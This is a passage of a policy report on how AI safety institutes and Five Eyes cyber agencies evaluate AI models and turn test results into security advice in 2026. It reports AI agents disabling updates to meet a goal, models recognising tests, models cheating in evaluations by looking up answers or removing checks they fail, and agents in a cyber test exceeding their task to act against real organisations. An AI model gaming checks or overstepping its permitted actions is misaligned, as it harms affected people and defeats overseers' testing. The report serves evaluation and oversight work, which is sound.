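- give it explicit rules on what not to do, which here would include switching off updates;
- withhold any permission that it does not need, such as control over the update settings;
- require a person to approve high-impact actions, and never let the agent decide which actions those are;
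- keep logs that the agent cannot alter, and compare its stated intentions with what it does;
- be able to return the system to an earlier, known good state.

The organisation can do all this without knowing whether its model would ever disable an update. This is a major advantage because new models come out faster than anyone can study them. But every approval takes up somebody's time, which offsets some of the time the organisation presumably bought the agent to save.

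An institute would want to know how often the model does it. To find out, evaluators could run a propensity evaluation, which tests how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. They might build a simulated server, give the model the uptime goal and control over the updates, and run the test a few hundred times. They could also vary the conditions, for instance by forbidding the shortcut or hinting that somebody is watching. This would give them a rate for each model and condition, along with records of what the model wrote as it chose.

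Even a careful test of this sort can mislead, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. *Best Practice* (2026), the first best practice document from the NAAIMES Network, warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so. How to measure this unstated awareness is still an open question.

Neither the cyber agencies nor the institutes tell an organisation what to do with such a rate. Suppose a model disables updates in two of every thousand simulated runs. That figure comes from a test server, and any of the organisation's own instructions, tools or ageing machines might change it. The cyber agencies tell organisations to evaluate agents continuously and to use the results in deciding whether to give the agents more freedom, but they set no threshold. An institute could report the rate, but would not normally decide whether it is acceptable for a water company. A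 small firm is unlikely to have the staff to run its own tests.

Part of this gap may close. AISI describes a 2026 post by Singapore's AI safety institute on how to use realistic environments and data to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. Testing this way would make the rate more relevant to the organisation, though someone would still have to decide what rate is acceptable.

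### The Network's advice to evaluators

The Network's document for outside evaluators covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. AISI divides the contents into four topics.

The first is choosing what to measure. Evaluators should define the ability they want to test before they start, and check that an existing benchmark measures it. A test on which every leading model scores near the top is of little use for comparing them.

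To make results comparable, evaluators should grade all models by the same criteria, but they need not give every model the same prompt. If they want to measure each model's best performance, a shared prompt that happens to suit one model would be unfair to the others.

Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts and settings until a test shows what a model can do. Evaluators may tune the prompts to the particular questions and then report an inflated score. NAAIMES therefore advises them to explore with two to five questions, tune on roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the set, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final result. These percentages are a rule of thumb. No question should appear in more than one group, and the Network's members regard failing to keep the data separate as one of the most common and serious mistakes.

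The last topic is running the test and finding errors. Evaluators should start with small runs, keep full records and read some of them, especially those of failed attempts. Models sometimes cheat in ways that an average score would not reveal, such as looking up the answers online or removing a check that they keep failing.

The institutes of nine countries and the EU built much of their first common practice on NIST AI 800-2, an American text by CAISI on automated benchmark tests that was still a draft when they cited it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft from 30 January to 31 March 2026. CAISI drew partly on its experience of testing models with American AI organisations, and divided the draft into three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting results. The Network's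 document follows the first two parts closely and often refers readers to the draft for detail. It adds more specific advice for outside evaluators, particularly on elicitation, and leaves out the interpretation of results.

In their guidance on agentic AI, the cyber agencies say that tests of agents' security can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. They write that these gaps make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably, and they call for better methods, realistic test datasets and shared findings.

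The Network's document does not meet that request because it excludes tests of agents, along with red teaming, propensity evaluations and uplift studies. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), which credits Australia's institute as a contributor, repeats these exclusions. The excluded methods include most of what an evaluator would need for the uptime example.

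There is a reasonable case for starting where the Network did, since its members expect new evaluators to begin with automated tests and say that many of the practices also apply to agents. They refer readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other published work for the additional problems that agents raise. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) also drew attention to agents, offering NIST its researchers' findings on their reliability. Still, a company that adopted agents in the summer of 2026 had security advice from six agencies but no agreed international method for testing whether its agents behaved as they should.

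### Who cites whom

The agentic guidance, like the 2023 Guidelines, names no AI safety institute. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners left the institutes out of the guidance's two-page resource list, although the institutes had published a good deal by May 2026, including work on agents.

The list includes NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, Britain's code of practice with its implementation guide, ETSI's baseline security requirements for AI, and two widely used catalogues of attacks. NIST published the Risk Management Framework before the American institute existed. The list does not include the draft of NIST AI 800-2, which had been public for three months.

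The Network's document, in turn, cites no guidance from a cyber agency among the 27 works in its bibliography. Timing explains some of this, since many of the sources were consulted in March 2026, before the agentic guidance appeared. But the bibliography also includes a Singaporean framework for agents dated 20 May, and the 2023 Guidelines had been available for more than two years.

Other joint publications may differ. The French-led analysis of February 2025, for example, calls for dialogue with AI safety institutes. The two communities also share some sources and contributors. The 2023 Guidelines list AI Verify, a testing toolkit from Singapore's media and technology regulator, and the Network's document refers evaluators to another of that regulator's testing guides. Scale AI contributed to the Guidelines three years before it released the chemistry benchmark with CAISI.

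A missing citation is weak evidence that the agencies and the institutes do not talk to each other, because government advice of this kind seldom cites its sources and nobody can cite an unpublished test result. Some of the language in the agentic guidance also resembles the institutes' work. The agencies recommend capability elicitation, and giving a model more computing time during a test to bring out its full abilities. They could have learned this from colleagues at an institute or from published research, and the text does not show which.

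In October 2026, the US agencies NIST and CISA, in collaboration with the NSA's AI security center, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents, according to ISSSource's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026). ISSSource credits no bodies from other Five Eyes countries.

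## How test results reach the cyber agencies

Britain has the best-documented route from a test result to published advice. UK AISI tracks how fast AI models are improving at hacking so that governments can prepare, and then works with "organisations like NCSC who publish advice to businesses", according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The two bodies worked this way in spring 2026, when a new model did much better than its predecessors.

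### The British tests

The process starts when a developer chooses to give UK AISI access to a model. Companies usually release models with filters that block dangerous requests. As a trusted tester, the institute can switch these filters off and test what the model can do without them.

UK AISI uses two kinds of cyber test. The simpler kind is a set of 96 self-contained tasks, each testing a particular skill at one of four difficulty levels. The other is a cyber range, a simulated network with built-in weaknesses, where the model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. In early 2026 the institute reported results for seven models on two of these ranges.

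The range it cites most often, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. A run of that length with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

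Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish the whole attack. CAISI (2026) published the latest results on 23 July, from a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

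| Model | Results published | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | Not stated | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Not stated | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| The most capable US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

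UK AISI also uses the self-contained tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. That change would mean an almost sixfold increase in a year instead of an almost threefold one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

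These estimates are rough. Only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, and most of the task times are expert estimates rather than measurements. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, because without the limit the best models succeed too often for the method to work. AISI also reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The ranges have a different weakness, which matters more for anyone writing security advice. They have no active defenders or defensive tools, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview's success therefore shows that it can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but is little evidence that it could do the same to a well-run bank.

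### From the tests to British advice

UK AISI and NCSC-UK co-wrote an article shortly before the Mythos results came out. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces it as the defensive counterpart to the institute's research on simulated attacks. The article covers how defenders can use AI to harden their systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate their response. This is good evidence that the institute's tests influenced the advice, because AISI connects the two and the cyber agency co-wrote the article.

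The two had already worked together in September 2025, when they examined how far the established practice of reporting software flaws could apply to the safeguards on AI models. The cyber agency's experience was useful to the institute in that work, so expertise passes in both directions.

By 16 April, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the government had sent an open letter to business leaders. The trade association techUK summarised it in techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), alongside UK AISI's finding that Mythos was substantially better at cyber attacks than any model it had tested before. The government made three recommendations:

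- boards should take cyber security seriously and use the government's code of practice on governing it;
- businesses should use Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme for protection against the most common attacks;
- they should follow NCSC-UK's advice and use its free Early Warning service.

None of this advice was specific to AI. The government told businesses to take the same steps they would against traditional threats, so the test results seem to have changed the urgency of the advice more than its content. techUK also repeated one result imprecisely, reporting that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months, whereas UK AISI's estimate was 4.7 months and applied only to the length of certain hacking tasks.

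There is a good reason for the advice to stay the same. Kate, a technical director at NCSC-UK who gives only a first name, told the magazine of BCS, the British computing society, that test environments inevitably differ from real operations and that nobody can realistically test every capability of an AI system. Powell's *Securing the age of AI* reports Kate's conclusion that organisations should design systems so that failures stay contained. An agency that reasons this way needs a rough estimate of how fast attackers are improving, which UK AISI can provide, rather than an exact score.

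Kate added that NCSC-UK works closely with the institute where their roles overlap, particularly on models with strong hacking abilities and on how well safeguards hold up.

### Trying the models on real code

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study from June 2026, starts from the problem that a model with a high score in a synthetic test may not be able to find and fix real vulnerabilities. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which NCSC-UK runs jointly with a government department, held weekly sessions in which officials used leading AI models to search the government's public code for vulnerabilities. Specialists from UK AISI and NCSC-UK worked with the officials.

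Over a month, teams from nine government organisations made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens. The organisations fixed all the critical findings and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the weaknesses. The total is less impressive than it looks because teams already knew about some of the weaknesses and had other protections in place.

The officials concluded that the model mattered less than how a team used it. The best results came from giving models narrow tasks within a structured process and having experts check the output. Models produced possible findings far faster than people could confirm them, and confirmed findings still had to go through the normal repair process. A cyber range does not measure any of this, though it probably matters a great deal to defenders with few staff.

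The exercise tested defence on public code, so it cannot show how a model would perform against a defended network. UK AISI plans to add active defenders to its ranges, and the coordination centre plans a second phase that includes private code.

### The American taskforce

In the United States, the cyber agencies have had a formal role in testing since November 2024, when the American institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chairs. The NSA, CISA, the Department of Energy, ten of its national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health were represented from the start. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to the Commerce Department. They work on cyber security as well as nuclear, chemical and biological risks.

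On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, staff from across government may take part in the evaluations and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

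So two of the six agencies that write the Five Eyes' joint guidance can learn directly from CAISI's tests, and the tests probably influence their advice. The evidence for this is weaker than the British article, because neither the taskforce's membership nor the agreements show that a test result changed a specific recommendation.

### The NSA becomes a tester

President Trump gave the NSA a much larger role on 2 June 2026 through Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other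 trusted partners.

The order gives NIST only a consultative role and does not mention CAISI. The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but would not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

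The NSA can draft advice much sooner when it tests a model itself, because it does not have to wait for another department's report. But the results are then not public, so outsiders cannot check how well the advice fits them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and judge models against it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, should assess models independently. This would improve the tests without making the results public. It would take extra time, but the centres already have secure facilities and contracts with the Defense Department.

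CAISI itself published less over the same months. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter to two senior White House officials about the reports. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department to explain why CAISI had reportedly lost two leaders, removed documents about its agreements with companies and been blocked from publishing its assessments.

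The pause was only partial, since the Kimi K3 assessment appeared in July. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, and publishing its assessment was probably easier than publishing the weaknesses of an American model.

### What allies can learn

UK AISI is better placed than most foreign bodies to learn what its US counterpart finds. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research and access to models. They published joint evaluations of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model later that year, and the Kimi K3 assessment shows they were still working together in the summer of 2026.

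The executive order provides for sharing assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate" and does not mention allied governments. The NSA could still pass results to its Five Eyes partners through intelligence channels. If it does, the public and the institutes in Japan and France have no way of knowing.

Allies can lose access to models as well as to test results. Reuters reported that in June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its Mythos models, and that the company disabled a version. UK AISI was testing a later version, Mythos 5, by the end of July, so any interruption to its work was short. But the American government can interfere with the first step of the British route even when the developer is willing to cooperate.

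### Canada, Australia and New Zealand

UK AISI announced a partnership with its Canadian counterpart in 2024. On 25 May 2026 it announced an agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute to work on good practice in evaluation and to share research findings. These agreements can bring British results to Canada and Australia, but someone there still has to pass them on to the Cyber Centre or the Australian Signals Directorate. The agreements are not evidence that this happens.

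New Zealand has no seat in the Network and relies on its cyber agency, NCSC-NZ. The agency says it is using frontier models and working with their providers to understand the risks and inform its advice, and that it also works with vendors who have been testing the models. It has published guidance for cyber defenders and business leaders on products "like Claude Mythos Preview", which it describes in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*.

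That guidance covers a model that UK AISI had tested, but this does not prove that the British results shaped the guidance. New Zealand had its own access and could talk to the companies. Its approach is cheaper than founding an institute and gives the people who write the advice some direct experience, but a small agency depends heavily on what providers choose to tell it.

### The call to action of June 2026

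Besides warning that risk assumptions "can become outdated in months, not years", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026), the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies used their call of 22 June to ask the leaders of organisations to do four things:

- understand and assess their risk, readiness and accountability;
- give priority to basic security practices and controls;
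- give those in charge of cyber security enough authority and resources;
- stay engaged as threats and guidance change.

Reuters said the three-page statement gave few details and mostly repeated core advice, such as fixing faulty software quickly and keeping systems offline unless they need to be online. The agency heads also encouraged defenders to use AI, as UK AISI and NCSC-UK had done in the spring.

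UK AISI's tests may have led to the call, though the institute does not say so directly. In July it wrote that the jumps in capability it observed in April had prompted "international warnings" about a rapidly changing cyber risk. The timing fits, and NCSC-UK had worked closely with the institute for two months before signing the call.

But the agencies may have been responding to the increase in what models can do rather than to UK AISI's measurement of it. Anthropic's announcement alone would have alarmed any competent cyber agency, and the NSA and CISA had access to American tests. When New Zealand's agency announced the call, it mentioned its own use of the models and its contacts with industry, but no AI safety institute. UK AISI's work probably influenced the British contribution, but its effect on the other five agencies is unknown.

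On 28 July 2026 AISI staff discovered that AI agents in a cyber test had gone beyond their task and taken harmful action against real people and organisations on the internet. This happened in 10 of 122 runs, and investigators found no resulting harm. In response, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) advised businesses to take basic security measures and referred them to the Five Eyes call and NCSC-UK's guidance. This is a documented link between a test and the agencies' advice, but it does not show that the test changed the advice.

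The incident may also make future tests harder to run. UK AISI had allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it. It now intends to control that access closely while keeping the tests as realistic as it can, and those aims partly conflict.

### Missing models and late advice

Both routes depend on developers voluntarily giving access to their models. A company with a worrying model has the most reason to refuse, because a bad result would harm it most. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress on the executive order, warns that major developers may decline to take part, that the criteria may cover too few models, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. It adds that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

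Testers can examine open-weight models without the developer's permission, but by then anyone else can download them too. UK AISI therefore regards the lag of open models behind closed ones, four to seven months in its July study, as time for defenders to prepare. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer withdraw it or reliably keep its safeguards in place.

Compared with that lag, the British government acted quickly in 2026, sending its letter within nine days of the Mythos announcement. The Five Eyes call came about eleven weeks after the announcement, when much of the preparation time had passed. In July Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to release by the 27th, completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts. It was still well behind the best American models, but closed models were no longer the only ones that could complete the attack.

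Advice that assumes a certain speed of attack goes out of date much faster than advice on basic security, which does not depend on which model an attacker uses. Kate told Powell that attackers were already taking less time to exploit a flaw after its disclosure, and that AI would very likely shorten the time further. A company that installs updates on last year's recommended schedule may therefore be exposed even though it is following the guidance.

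NCSC-UK can publish a new article within days, but joint guidance takes longer. UK AISI had to revise its estimate of the pace of AI improvement within a single winter.
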